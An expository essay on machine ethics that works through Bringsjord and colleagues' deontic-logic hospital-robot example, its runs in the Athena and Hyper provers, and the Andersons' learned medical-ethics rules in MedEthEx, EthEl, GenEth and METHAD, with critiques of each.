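The story takes place in 2020, fourteen years ahead of the article. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but should come off it gradually as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain, and whose pain medication is very expensive. The example considers only two actions, both deliberately unsavoury:

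- *term*: ending H1's life support without human authorisation, to get organs for five people who will otherwise die soon.
- *delay*: delaying H2's pain medication, to save money for a hospital that has little.

As before, [R1: p] means that R1 sees to it that p. Ob[R1: p] means that R1 ought to see to it that p. Bringsjord and colleagues treat this "ought to see to it" as a single operator, because they accept Horty's distinction between what an agent ought to do and what ought to be. The four codes have the names J, J*, O and O*, and each name also serves as a sentence that is true when the code is in force:

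- J implies Ob[R1: term].
- J* implies J, and J* implies Ob[R2: delay].
- O implies Ob[R2: not delay].
- O* implies O, and O* implies Ob[R1: not term].

J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J* extends the harshness to R2. O is a common-sense code for R2, and O* extends the benevolence to R1. In the article's English gloss of J*, R1 ought to delay the medication, but in the formula R2 ought to. The slip is harmless on paper, but a prover would accept either version, so only a person comparing the English with the formula would catch it.

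The premises also rank what the robots might bring about:

| R1 sees to it that | R2 sees to it that | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| life support continues | H2 gets the drug on time | +!! (best) |
| life support continues | the drug is late | − (bad) |
| life support ends | H2 gets the drug on time | −! (very bad) |
| life support ends | the drug is late | −!! (worst) |

Each row is a formula. The top one is "([R1: not term] and [R2: not delay]) implies (+!!)". Bringsjord and colleagues use marks instead of numbers to avoid suggesting that outcomes must be measured in a utilitarian way.

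The last premise connects duties to behaviour. For each robot R and any p,

Ob[R: Ob[R: p]] implies [R: p].

If a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p, then it does see to it that p. Bringsjord and colleagues reserve the word "stringent" for these doubled duties, which they consider more demanding than ordinary ones, such as a duty to arrive on time for a meeting.

The codes contain only ordinary duties, so the proof needs a step from Ob[R1: not term] to the doubled version. The article omits this step, but it follows from the logic. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026) explains that in the traditional logic of this kind, the ideal worlds at a given moment lie within that moment and are the same from each of its worlds. So if R1 has a duty in one of the moment's worlds, it has that duty in all of them, whatever it chooses.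 Every choice R1 could make then guarantees that the duty exists, so R1 trivially ought to see to it that the duty exists. The reverse step also holds, because there is always at least one ideal world. Ordinary and stringent duties are therefore equivalent, and the premise amounts to assuming that the robots do everything they ought to do.

### Why only O* guarantees the best outcome

Suppose O* is in force.

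1. O and Ob[R1: not term], from the two parts of O* by modus ponens.
2. Ob[R2: not delay], from O by modus ponens.
3. [R1: not term] and [R2: not delay], because the robots do what they ought to do.
4. (+!!), from the top row of the table.

To show that another code does *not* guarantee the best outcome, we need a situation in which all the premises are true and (+!!) is false. Under O, R2 delivers the drug, but R1 has no duty either way and might end life support. Under J, R1 ends it. Under J*, R1 ends it and R2 withholds the drug. The four queries ask whether each code, together with the other premises, implies (+!!):

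| Code | R1's duty | R2's duty | Provable outcome | Implies (+!!)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | end life support | none stated | none | No |
| O | none stated | give the drug on time | none | No |
| J* | end life support | delay the drug | −!! | No |
| O* | continue life support | give the drug on time | +!! | Yes |

A "no" means only that no proof exists, so the three codes that receive this answer can still leave H1 with quite different prospects. She may well survive under O, since nothing makes R1 end her life support, but under J and J* she will die if R1 does its duty.

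O looks even better under the method's rule that a robot must prove an action is permitted before taking it. Under O, R1 cannot prove that it may end life support, so it would have to stop and ask people, and H1 would stay on the machine. The four queries assume that the robots fulfil their duties but do not include this rule. Under J the rule would not protect H1. Whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so R1 could prove that it may kill her.

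The article gives two accounts of who chooses the code. Its authors hope that human overseers will have required O*, but they also write that their technique ensures that O* is selected, because only O* yields the best outcome. When Murakami retold the example in 2007, he adopted the second account, in which the system picks the code. If so, the people who ranked the outcomes made the real decision, and the prover found the code that matched their ranking.

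### Running it in Athena

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes how Arkoudas and his colleagues encoded Murakami's system in Athena, an interactive proof system, using *natural deduction*. A proof in this style starts from suppositions, as mathematicians' proofs often do. The user supposes O*, derives (+!!), and concludes that O* implies (+!!). Athena works with the axioms and rules of inference, not with Horty's tree of histories, so the duties come entirely from the codes and Athena never calculates which action dominates another.

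The team had already implemented the same general method with a logic of knowledge, and found that similar logics could share much of the code. They predicted that programmers would one day use libraries of ethical reasoning patterns as routinely as they use other software libraries.

Bringsjord and colleagues also explain how to repeat the proof with any ordinary first-order prover, which has no operators for duty. The trick is to turn formulas into objects that the prover can talk about. The term n(term) names the formula "not term", and o(r1, n(term)) names "R1 ought to see to it that not term". A predicate T marks the formulas that count as theorems. The second part of O* becomes

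O* implies T(o(r1, n(term))).

Modus ponens becomes the ordinary statement that if T holds of "x implies y" and of x, then T holds of y. Once the other rules are encoded in the same way, the proofs are easy, provided that the robots fulfil their duties.

That proviso is the weak point. Bringsjord and colleagues leave it to people to establish with an interactive prover, and they compare its form to a theorem of ordinary modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. The comparison is misleading because the proviso cannot be a theorem of Horty's logic. Suppose R1 has two options, one worth 1 in which life support continues and one worth 0 in which it ends. R1 ought to take the better option, but it can take the other, and then the proviso is false. The proviso is a claim about how reliably engineers have built R1, which deontic reasoning cannot establish.

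Treating the assumption as a law that holds whatever R1 chooses also has the odd consequence that, under O*, none of R1's options ends life support. Van Berkel and Lyon compare ten versions of the principle that "ought" implies "can". One allows a duty only if it could go unfulfilled, so a robot that cannot fail has no duties. Horty's logic requires only that the agent be able to do what it ought to do, so it permits duties that cannot go unfulfilled.

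### From Athena to Hyper

Furbach and colleagues were the next to run the example, using the prover Hyper, which they had already applied to Chisholm's paradox. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (2014) closes with the two robots as an example of a new research area, the formalisation of robot ethics. Furbach and colleagues work the example through in full, and Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) give a shorter account in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*. They went back to SDL, citing Murakami's finding that her version of Horty's logic does not differ essentially from it. The change makes little difference to this example, because no step of the proof depends on dominance or on the independence of agents.

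Let e be "R1 ends H1's life support", d "R2 delays H2's drug" and best "the best outcome occurs". The agents now appear only inside the names of the sentences. O* implies O and Ob(not e), and O implies Ob(not d). Getting these formulas into Hyper takes three steps:

1. *SDL to description logic.* Each sentence becomes the class of possible worlds where it is true, and a relation r leads from each world to its ideal worlds. Ob(not d) becomes "every world that r leads to is outside the class d". The no-conflict axiom becomes "r leads from every world to at least one world".
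2. *Description logic to clauses.* A program breaks the result into simple implications. "O implies Ob(not d)", for instance, amounts to this: if O is true in x, r leads from x to y, and d is true in y, there is a contradiction.
3. *Search.* Hyper tries to construct a situation that satisfies every clause. If all attempts end in contradiction, no such situation exists.

Furbach and colleagues fit the query to this kind of search by looking for a counterexample. They give Hyper all the rules, O*, and Pe(not best), which means that the best outcome does not hold in at least one ideal world. If the set is unsatisfiable, O* guarantees the best outcome in every ideal world.

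We can follow the search by hand. Let x be the actual world, where O* is true, and let y be an ideal world in which best is false. From O* we get Ob(not e) and Ob(not d), so both e and d are false in y. The ranking has a rule that "not e and not d" implies best, so best is true in y. This contradicts the choice of y, so the set is unsatisfiable. If we replace O* with O, the search succeeds, because there can be an ideal world in which R2 gives the drug on time and R1 ends life support. Further tests showed that J and J* are also insufficient.

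The proof applies the ranking in world y, not in the actual world. A rule like "(not e and not d) implies best" normally holds only in a world where it is asserted, so Furbach and colleagues add a copy of each outcome rule with Ob in front. One layer of copies is enough because the example never nests one Ob inside another. In a second version, they put the rules in the part of the description logic for statements true of everything, which makes the rules hold in all worlds.

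Hyper took 0.048 seconds for the proof, or 2.596 seconds including the translation into clauses. Pellet, a reasoner built for description logics, took 2.548 seconds.

### Ideal robots and actual robots

The 2006 conclusion was that the best outcome occurs. The 2014 conclusion is Ob(best), meaning that the best outcome occurs in every ideal world. The premises and conclusion of this SDL version can all be true even if R1 has actually switched off H1's life support. The proof does not assume that robots do their duty, but it does not show that H1 survives. Furbach and colleagues write that O* "ensures" the best outcome, but this holds only where everybody does what they ought to do. To recover the 2006 conclusion, one would have to add that Ob(not e) implies "not e", and likewise for d, which restores the old assumption for these two acts.

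The new version also weakens R1's obligation. Ob(not e) requires R1 not to end life support itself, while Ob[R1: not term] requires it to see to it that life support does not end. The article's gloss on O*, that H1's life is sustained, fits the stronger requirement. But if a nurse can unplug the ventilator, none of R1's options guarantees that life support continues, so in Horty's logic R1 cannot have a duty to see to it. O* would then contradict the fact that the nurse can unplug the ventilator, and from that contradiction a prover could derive even a permission to kill H1. Letting "term" stand for R1's own act, as e does in the new version, removes the contradiction.

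Plain negation also closes a gap in the ranking, because either e or "not e" must hold. In a logic of agency, R1 might do something that guarantees neither that life support continues nor that it ends, such as starting a risky repair of the ventilator, and none of the four original outcome rules would then apply.

Researchers no longer have to leave agents out of the logic to get a working prover. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) presents a proof-search algorithm for logics of duty and agency that checks for loops to ensure that the search ends.

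### What the formulas leave out

The ranking of outcomes already contains the ethical verdict. If we exchange the labels (+!!) and (−!!) and run the four queries again, J* is the only code that implies (+!!), and the same method recommends killing H1 and leaving H2 in pain. No formula makes (+!!) better than (−!!), because the prover treats both simply as sentences. The two middle labels do not affect the result, since no query mentions them. Under the original labels, the method selects O* because it requires exactly the two things that someone has labelled best.

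Choosing a code by the outcome of following it also resembles rule utilitarianism, at least in form, which is in some tension with the researchers' wish to stay neutral between ethical theories. A strict deontologist would forbid killing H1 for her organs however the outcome was labelled, and would not need the table. Dyoub and colleagues judge that deontic logics suit law-based ethical systems with well-defined permissions and prohibitions, but not systems that judge acts by their consequences. The intensive-care example includes consequences only because the researchers who built it attached them to the actions by hand.

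The formulas omit most of the medical details in the story, including that H1 is expected to recover, that five people need organs and that the drug is expensive. The English description of term includes "without human authorisation", but term itself is a single indivisible symbol. The prover would therefore return the same result if H1 were dying, or if she had asked for her life support to end. The symbol "delay" has no duration, so a ten-minute delay and an all-night delay are the same act. The formulas also don't specify a dose, so R2 could satisfy O* by giving H2 ten times the prescribed amount on time.

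Bringsjord and colleagues write that a real code would classify every basic action a hospital robot could perform, but they included only two to keep the explanation simple. That is reasonable for showing that the system runs, but it doesn't test whether people could write the full code, which would have to cover dose, consent and prognosis.

### The authors' own worries

Bringsjord and colleagues end with three problems. The first is human wrongdoing, the gap that Chisholm's surgeon exposed. They reply that some deontic logics can handle such cases and that they are working to adapt and mechanise them. Suppose a doctor in the intensive-care unit switches off H1's ventilator by mistake. If "term" covers anyone's act, the 2006 premises become contradictory, because O* and the assumption about duties together prove that life support continues. The SDL version stays consistent, since only the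 ideal worlds have to be free of the mistake, but it contains no duty to switch the ventilator back on or call for help.

They also worry about speed, because proofs tend to take longer in more expressive logics. They estimate that the code, the ontology and the facts about a hospital would come to no more than about four million formulas, and that programs could already reason over sets of that size fast enough. Provers were also getting faster every year, though the problem had to be translated into first-order logic to use them. Hyper's times do not show whether a prover could cope at that scale, since its input was roughly a dozen formulas, few enough to check by hand. Consistency may be the harder problem, since a single contradiction would make every proof worthless. Furbach and colleagues note that normative knowledge in large databases often leads to inconsistencies, and they planned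 to combine deontic logic with defeasible logic, in which rules can give way to exceptions.

Generality is the remaining problem, and here Bringsjord and colleagues concede a good deal. The method will not work for every robot in every environment. It needs a code, so where people cannot formulate one it is useless. Even a code that fits in a sentence can be demanding. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Bringsjord and colleagues render it like this:

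For every robot x, human y and state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then Ob[x: not p].

This rule needs a richer logic than the hospital example, because it generalises over states of affairs. It would also be disastrous in a hospital. A surgeon's incision injures the patient, so every robot in the building would have a duty to stop every operation. A narrower definition of "injurious" would have to account for consent, expected benefit and risk, and would therefore include most of a medical code.

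Bringsjord and colleagues strongly recommend against deploying robots in life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can express the governing principles in clear English or another natural language. The principle is easy to state for the act they called term, since hardly anyone would dispute that a robot must not kill a recovering patient for her organs. It is much harder to state the principles an intensive-care robot would need for patients who are not recovering.

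## Learning how to weigh medical duties from ethicists' verdicts, 2005 to 2022

People can often tell what to do about a particular patient without being able to state the principle behind their judgement. The computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson therefore gave a program a few cases that ethicists had already judged, and the program worked out a rule for weighing medical duties. Bringsjord's group, by contrast, was writing ethical codes by hand at the time.

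They began with Jeremy, a program that implements Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and does no learning. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain its arithmetic in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. For each person affected, the user rates the pleasure an action will bring from −2 to 2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results. Suppose we enter the killing of H1, the recovering patient in the intensive-care example. If we rate the five rescues as very pleasant and very likely, they add 8 and the death subtracts 1.6, so Jeremy recommends killing H1.

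Cases of this kind led Anderson and colleagues to give up utilitarianism for Ross's prima facie duties, which can override one another. Ross had left the weighing of these duties to intuition. Anderson and colleagues objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, and they wanted a procedure instead.

### MedEthEx

MedEthEx, their medical adviser, deals with a single question. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a health-care worker recommends. Should the worker accept the refusal, or try again to change the patient's mind? Forcing the treatment on the patient is not an option. Each of the two actions gets a score for three of the four principles, with justice left out:

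- *Nonmaleficence* runs from −2, if the action will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented, to +2, if it will probably prevent severe harm.
- *Beneficence* runs from −2, if the other action would probably have improved the patient's quality of life significantly, to +2, if this one will.
- *Autonomy* is −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that the worker thinks is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is.

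A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the illness well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

The program learns the relation supersedes(A1, A2), which means that action A1 is ethically preferable to action A2. It uses *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that takes true and false examples of a relation and searches for logical rules that cover all the true ones and none of the false ones. Every verdict supplies one true example and one false one. If accepting is right, supersedes(accept, try again) is true and supersedes(try again, accept) is false.

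We can work through the method by hand with two patients who refuse the same antibiotic. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill them. One patient has an irrational fear of medicines, and the other has long-standing religious beliefs that forbid taking them. Each triple lists the scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| Reason for refusing | Try again | Accept | Right action | Right minus wrong |
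|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational fear | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 1) | Try again | (4, 4, −2) |
| Religious belief | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |

The variables n, b and a are the differences between A1 and A2 on the three duties. The search starts from the most general rule, under which every action supersedes every other, and raises the lower limits on n, b and a until the rule covers no false examples.

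1. *Fear.* The true example is (4, 4, −2) and the false one is (−4, −4, 2). Requiring n ≥ −3 shuts out the false example. A limit on b would have done just as well, so the choice is arbitrary at this stage.
2. *Belief.* The true example is (−4, −4, 3) and the false one is (4, 4, −3), and the rule "n ≥ −3" gets both wrong. Adding a ≥ −2 shuts out the false example. No single set of limits can let in both true examples and keep out both false ones, so the program adds an alternative clause, a ≥ 3.

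The rule is now "(n ≥ −3 and a ≥ −2) or a ≥ 3". It handles both patients but is still too loose, because it ranks each action above the other when a patient's refusal is based on a misunderstanding and nothing medical is at stake.

Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on the religious refusal and three further cases:

- A patient refuses a medicine that could only ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe. The doctor should accept this, since so little good is at stake. The difference is (0, −2, 2).
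- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months with little pain. He has convinced himself that he has no cancer. The doctor should try again: (2, 2, −2).
- A patient refuses simple, safe surgery for a large growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life. The doctor puts the refusal down to depression and should try again: (0, 4, −2).

From these four cases the program learned that A1 supersedes A2 if at least one of the following holds:

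1. a ≥ 3
2. n ≥ −1 and b ≥ −3 and a ≥ −1
3. n ≥ 1 and a ≥ −2
4. b ≥ 3 and a ≥ −2

In words, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or severely violate beneficence. The frightened patient's case was not among the four, but clause 3 covers it and gives the right answer.

The scales allow 18 combinations of three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit and two of autonomy. Under the rule, the worker should always accept a fully autonomous refusal, which covers nine combinations. In the other nine, the worker should accept the refusal only if there is no harm at stake and at most a modest benefit, and should try again in the remaining seven. Anderson and colleagues found that the rule was right about all 14 combinations they had not used in training. They took the right answers from a book by the bioethicists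 Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their own team. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because there are few combinations and each training case supplied one of the rule's four clauses.

The form of the rule matters more. An alternative rule that gave each duty a weight and added up the points could not fit even these few verdicts, because full autonomy works as a veto here. If the weights are N, B and A, all positive, the chemotherapy case requires 2N + 2B > 2A, and so 4N + 4B > 4A. The religious refusal requires 3A > 4N + 4B. Together these give 3A > 4A, which is impossible when A is positive.

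Much of the ethical judgement goes into assigning the scores, before the program starts. Somebody has to judge whether the man with the growth is depressed or has simply made up his mind, and raising his autonomy score from +1 to +2 reverses the verdict. MedEthEx asks the user a series of questions to arrive at the scores. But a doctor who thinks a refusal is foolish will be tempted to judge it less than fully autonomous, an inference the Mental Capacity Act forbids in assessments of capacity.

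### From adviser to robot

In MedEthEx, a person decides whether to follow the advice. *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008) instead describes a system that acts by itself. EthEl reminds an elderly patient to take a medicine and, if the patient refuses, decides whether to accept the refusal or notify a doctor. It uses the rule from MedEthEx, with notifying the doctor in place of trying again.

The doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The doctor also enters the same two figures for the benefit. The program uses this information to calculate how the scores change over time. Soon after a refusal, the missed dose has had little effect on the patient, so respect for autonomy prevails. Later, the possible harm may be large enough for the rule to favour notifying. The rule never favours notifying if a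 missed dose only makes the patient slightly less comfortable.

By 2010 the Andersons had put the rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot that can walk up to a patient, bring the medicine, talk, and email the doctor. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, they described it as the first robot, as far as they knew, to rely on an ethical principle. In this version, the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the patient's welfare. They no longer require the refusal to be less than fully autonomous, and they assume that the patient is a competent adult. The robot would therefore email the doctor about the man who refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds, whereas MedEthEx would accept his refusal.

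This has a reasonable defence, since an email is not treatment and a doctor is better placed than a small robot to find out why somebody has refused. But it means the robot no longer applies the one distinction that decided the antibiotic cases.

Many likely users don't fit the assumption of clear competence. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* reports that mild cognitive impairment affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over, and it lists medication reminders among the tasks for which care robots will need ethical guidance. The companion robot ElliQ already does some of these tasks in people's homes. It keeps track of a user's medicines and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell, according to *Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026).

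### GenEth and its test

MedEthEx used duties and scales that were fixed in advance. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) let an ethicist build them up in a dialogue with the program. Suppose two patients refuse a tablet and have identical scores, but the ethicist wants the doctor to hear about only one of them. GenEth detects the contradiction, which is a useful check on the ethicist as well as on the program. If both verdicts are right, the scores must have missed some difference, so the ethicist has to add a feature, such as a history of strokes, or use a finer scale for an existing one.

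The Nao robot then got a more detailed rule. Slides by Anderson and Anderson (2017) list ten things it can perceive, including a low battery, a refused medicine and a patient who has not moved for a long time. It has six possible actions: charging, reminding, engaging with the patient, warning, notifying and looking for a task. The robot scores each action on seven duties, including keeping commitments and staying ready for use, then sorts the actions with the learned rule and performs the top one. It can repeat this about ten times a second. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) describe the system in a simulated and a real robot.

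To evaluate GenEth's rules, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the system 123 times out of 140, or 88%. Most of them agreed with it on every question, and all five agreed with it on 17. Most of the disagreement concerned refused treatment, the problem MedEthEx originally addressed.

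One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without that ethicist, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%, with individual scores ranging from 75% to 89%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, which GenEth's rules fit by construction, so those questions could only test whether other ethicists shared the verdicts used to train the program. This matters because the method depends on a consensus, but it doesn't show that the rules extend correctly to new cases. Only about eleven questions, spread over four areas, tested that.

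Anderson and Anderson expect better results if the questions reflect each case's ethical features more directly. They may well be right, but ethicists who read a case sorted into the system's categories are no longer checking whether those categories are the right ones. Even when the ethicists agree with the system's answers, they might not give the reasons encoded in the rule.

### Whose verdicts?

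Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, reject ethicists' intuitions as a standard. They point to experiments in which morally irrelevant cues influence people's intuitions, and they argue that professional ethicists do no better. They acknowledge that their evidence for the second claim is indirect, because the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. They also object that the method does not help where ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson reply that machines should not make decisions in such cases, and Hooker and Kim answer that not choosing is also a choice. A robot whose patient refuses a heart drug does have to do something, even if it only waits.

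Another of their objections seems to me mistaken. They argue that if violating one person's autonomy would benefit ten thousand others, the violation would need a score of −10,001 for the system to forbid it. That would be true of a system that adds up points, but MedEthEx's rule never adds one duty to another. Under its first clause, an action with a three-point lead on autonomy is chosen whatever the benefit of the alternative.

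Hooker and Kim's criticism is more convincing about the reminders. In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient declines a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable, and the approved verdict is that the robot should not notify anyone, out of respect for the patient's autonomy. For Hooker and Kim, an action violates autonomy only if it interferes with something the patient has a coherent plan to do. The patient may prefer the doctor not to know, but the robot's message does not stop the patient from doing anything.

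It would be different if the care home withdrew privileges after a refusal. For that situation Hooker and Kim propose a rule with a condition of informed consent:

(the patient has consented to notification and has not taken the medicine) ⇒ the robot notifies the supervisor.

Hooker and Kim test the rule against plans that patients might have. One patient plans to take the medicine and then use the privileges. Another, who never consented, plans to refuse the medicine and use the privileges anyway. The rule's conditions contradict both plans, so it does not apply and cannot interfere with either. Without the consent condition, the rule does interfere with the second patient's plan, and Hooker and Kim count the rule as unethical.

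The derivation usefully shows which condition makes the rule acceptable, but it depends almost entirely on a definition of autonomy that leaves out privacy. Many patients would object to a robot that reported them to their doctor, even if nothing else followed from the report. Hooker and Kim say they have removed any reliance on moral intuition, yet they would need something very like it to defend this definition against those patients.

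Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, thinks the Andersons consulted the wrong people. Misselhorn argues that people in a liberal society are entitled to their own conception of the good, so the values of those who receive care should count for more than those of experts. Misselhorn also finds three duties too few, since privacy, dignity and mental well-being matter in elder care too, and objects that the learned rule treats all patients alike. GenEth can add duties, but it still applies one rule to everybody, so this last objection stands.

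Misselhorn instead proposes a robot that presents scenarios to its user during a training phase and learns how that person ranks values such as autonomy and health. It would then intervene less obtrusively with someone who cares more about being left alone than about avoiding a fall. However, old people who feel useless may ask for less than they are entitled to. Misselhorn would address this risk through interviews and focus groups when researchers draw up the list of values, but these would come too early to detect the problem in a particular user.

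### METHAD

MedEthEx dealt with only one of the many dilemmas that hospital ethics committees face. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) built METHAD to advise on a wide range of them. They based it on the four principles but left out justice, because countries and philosophers disagree so much about what a fair distribution of care would be.

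METHAD takes twenty facts about a case as input, including how much the treatment is likely to lengthen or improve the patient's life, how probable side effects are, whether the patient has the capacity to decide, and how well an advance directive fits the situation. It feeds them into a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a network of 21 labelled nodes with 54 weighted connections. Each node multiplies the values it receives by the connections' weights, adds the results, and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the sum into a number between 0 and 1. With invented weights of 2 for capacity and 1 for adulthood, an adult with capacity gives the autonomy node a sum of 3, which a common S-shaped curve turns into 0.95. An adult without capacity gives a sum of 1, which becomes 0.73. The nodes pass on their values until the values settle, and METHAD recommends the treatment if the final node's value is at least 0.5.

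A genetic algorithm sets the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose answers are closest to the desired ones, recombines them with occasional random changes, and repeats. The desired answers came from 69 cases in published collections. Where a collection did not suggest a solution, the team's ethicists recorded what they thought an ethics committee would most likely decide.

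Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, in three different splits with ten models for each. It agreed with the desired answers in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. The test results vary a good deal by type:

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
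| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

These percentages are rough because there were so few cases of each type. Still, 60% on futile treatment is not much better than chance, and families and doctors often need advice on such cases.

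METHAD's most instructive error concerned competent patients who refuse a highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood. Its support for treating them against their will was 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In most of the training cases, a large gain in life expectancy with few side effects was paired with a recommendation to treat, and the algorithm had trouble learning that a refusal can override these benefits. The team reduced the error by adding variations of the cases in which autonomy was decisive. As the arithmetic of the MedEthEx cases suggests, a veto is hard to produce from weighted sums.

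### The debate about advice from algorithms

Meier, Hein and colleagues' project website, *METHAD*, lists 26 published commentaries on the article. One, by Aurelia Sauerbrei, Nina Hallowell and Angeliki Kerasidou, is titled "A Technically Sweet Solution to a Non-Problem". PhilArchive includes it among the works that Meier and colleagues cite in a later reply. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, compare METHAD with their own ADC model, which assesses the agent, the deed and the consequences instead of applying the four principles.

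Meier and colleagues had raised several objections themselves. An advisory program can only consider the information entered on its form. If METHAD's form left out losses in quality of life, the program would learn to recommend an extra year of life in excruciating pain. They chose the form's twenty questions by studying the discussions of ethics committees, and accept that only larger trials will show whether any are missing. They also address the worry that nobody can follow the algorithm's reasoning. They reply that every node has a meaning and that users can watch the recommendation rise and fall on a graph as the principles come into play, but concede that a good discussion among ethicists would still be easier to follow.

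The broadest objection is that decisions like these call for empathy and human contact. METHAD's developers respond that they do not intend the system to be used unsupervised in the foreseeable future. They suggest it could train students, or give patients and relatives informal guidance in matters too minor for a committee. Training students seems easy to defend, because a teacher can discuss the wrong answers. Guidance for relatives is riskier because the algorithm disagrees with the ethicists in a quarter of new cases, and a family may have nobody at hand to notice when it does.

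General-purpose language models can now give ethical advice without special training on cases. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023) compared GPT-4's answers to dilemmas from a New York Times column with those of its columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Online participants, business students and a panel of academics and clergy found no significant difference in usefulness, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *GPT as ethical advisor* (2024). The dilemmas were not clinical, and readers' judgments of usefulness are a weaker test than agreement with a considered verdict.

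### Learned rules and deontic proofs

Anderson and Anderson grant that the work of Bringsjord and colleagues is further evidence that ethics is computable, but object that it does not supply the principles a robot needs. The objection is fair, because in the intensive-care example people had to settle the verdict on H1 before the prover could do anything. MedEthEx also depends on human verdicts, but it extends four of them to fourteen other combinations. It can also justify its advice by citing a clause and the case behind it. For example, a doctor who wonders why the program recommends another talk with the frightened patient can look at the case of the man who refused chemotherapy.

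When a deontic code does not cover an action, the prover finds no proof and the robot stops, but a learned rule may still give an answer. Anderson and colleagues describe part of what their rule covers as somewhat speculative, because the program assumes the rule is right about untested cases there until somebody finds a counterexample. A doctor using an advisory program can catch a wrong answer, but a robot may act on it and harm a patient.

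The rule's consistency is limited in the same way. In all 18 combinations, nonmaleficence and beneficence never favour opposite actions, because the treatment never does any harm. Suppose an operation would greatly improve a patient's life but carries some risk of injury, and the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous. Trying again might score (−1, 2, −1) and accepting (1, −2, 1). Trying again then leads by (−2, 4, −2), which satisfies clause 4, and accepting leads by (2, −4, 2), which satisfies clause 3, so each action supersedes the other. No training case contained a conflict between doing good and avoiding harm, so the rule leaves that conflict as unresolved as it was in Ross.

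A program can treat such a result as a tie, but this can cause problems when a robot sorts its actions. Take three actions with equal scores for autonomy and these scores for nonmaleficence and beneficence: A (0, −2), B (−2, 2) and C (2, −2). Under the MedEthEx rule, A ties with B and B ties with C, yet C beats A. A program that only compared neighbours in the list A, B, C would leave the order unchanged and perform A. The Nao robot's later rule has different clauses but the same form, which does not exclude the problem.

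Because MedEthEx's rule is a logical formula, a prover can look for pairs of actions that supersede each other before anyone installs the rule. Each pair it finds is a new case to put to the ethicists. However, the rule cannot express that an action is forbidden. If the only options were to end H1's life support or to leave H2 in pain all night, it would rank them, whereas a deontic code can forbid both and make the robot call for help.

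METHAD covers far more of clinical ethics than MedEthEx, but much less can be proved about it. A hospital that never wants to treat competent adults against their will can write one line of deontic logic, "(the patient refuses and has capacity) implies Fo(treat)", and a prover will apply it to every such patient, however much the treatment would help. With METHAD, Meier and colleagues could only add more examples and check whether the number came down.

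## End-of-life rules and the doctrine of double effect, from 2015 on

A single formula of deontic logic can express the ban on treating competent adults against their will. Hospitals also need rules for patients who can no longer speak for themselves, and for drugs that relieve suffering but may kill. Doctors and philosophers rely on several distinctions in these cases, most of which standard deontic logic (SDL) cannot express.

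Withholding a treatment means not starting it, and withdrawing it means stopping it. Under the American Medical Association's *Withholding or Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2022), patients with capacity may decline any treatment or have it stopped, even if they will probably die as a result and whether or not they are terminally ill. The Association sees no ethical difference between withholding and withdrawing. A rule about switching off a ventilator would cover only withdrawal, so it is better to write the rule about whether the patient gets the treatment.

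The distinction between killing and letting die depends on what causes the death. Many doctors hold that a patient who is taken off a ventilator dies of the illness, whereas a lethal injection kills the patient. The "implies" of standard deontic logic (SDL) does not express causation, so a formalisation of this distinction needs a separate account of causes.

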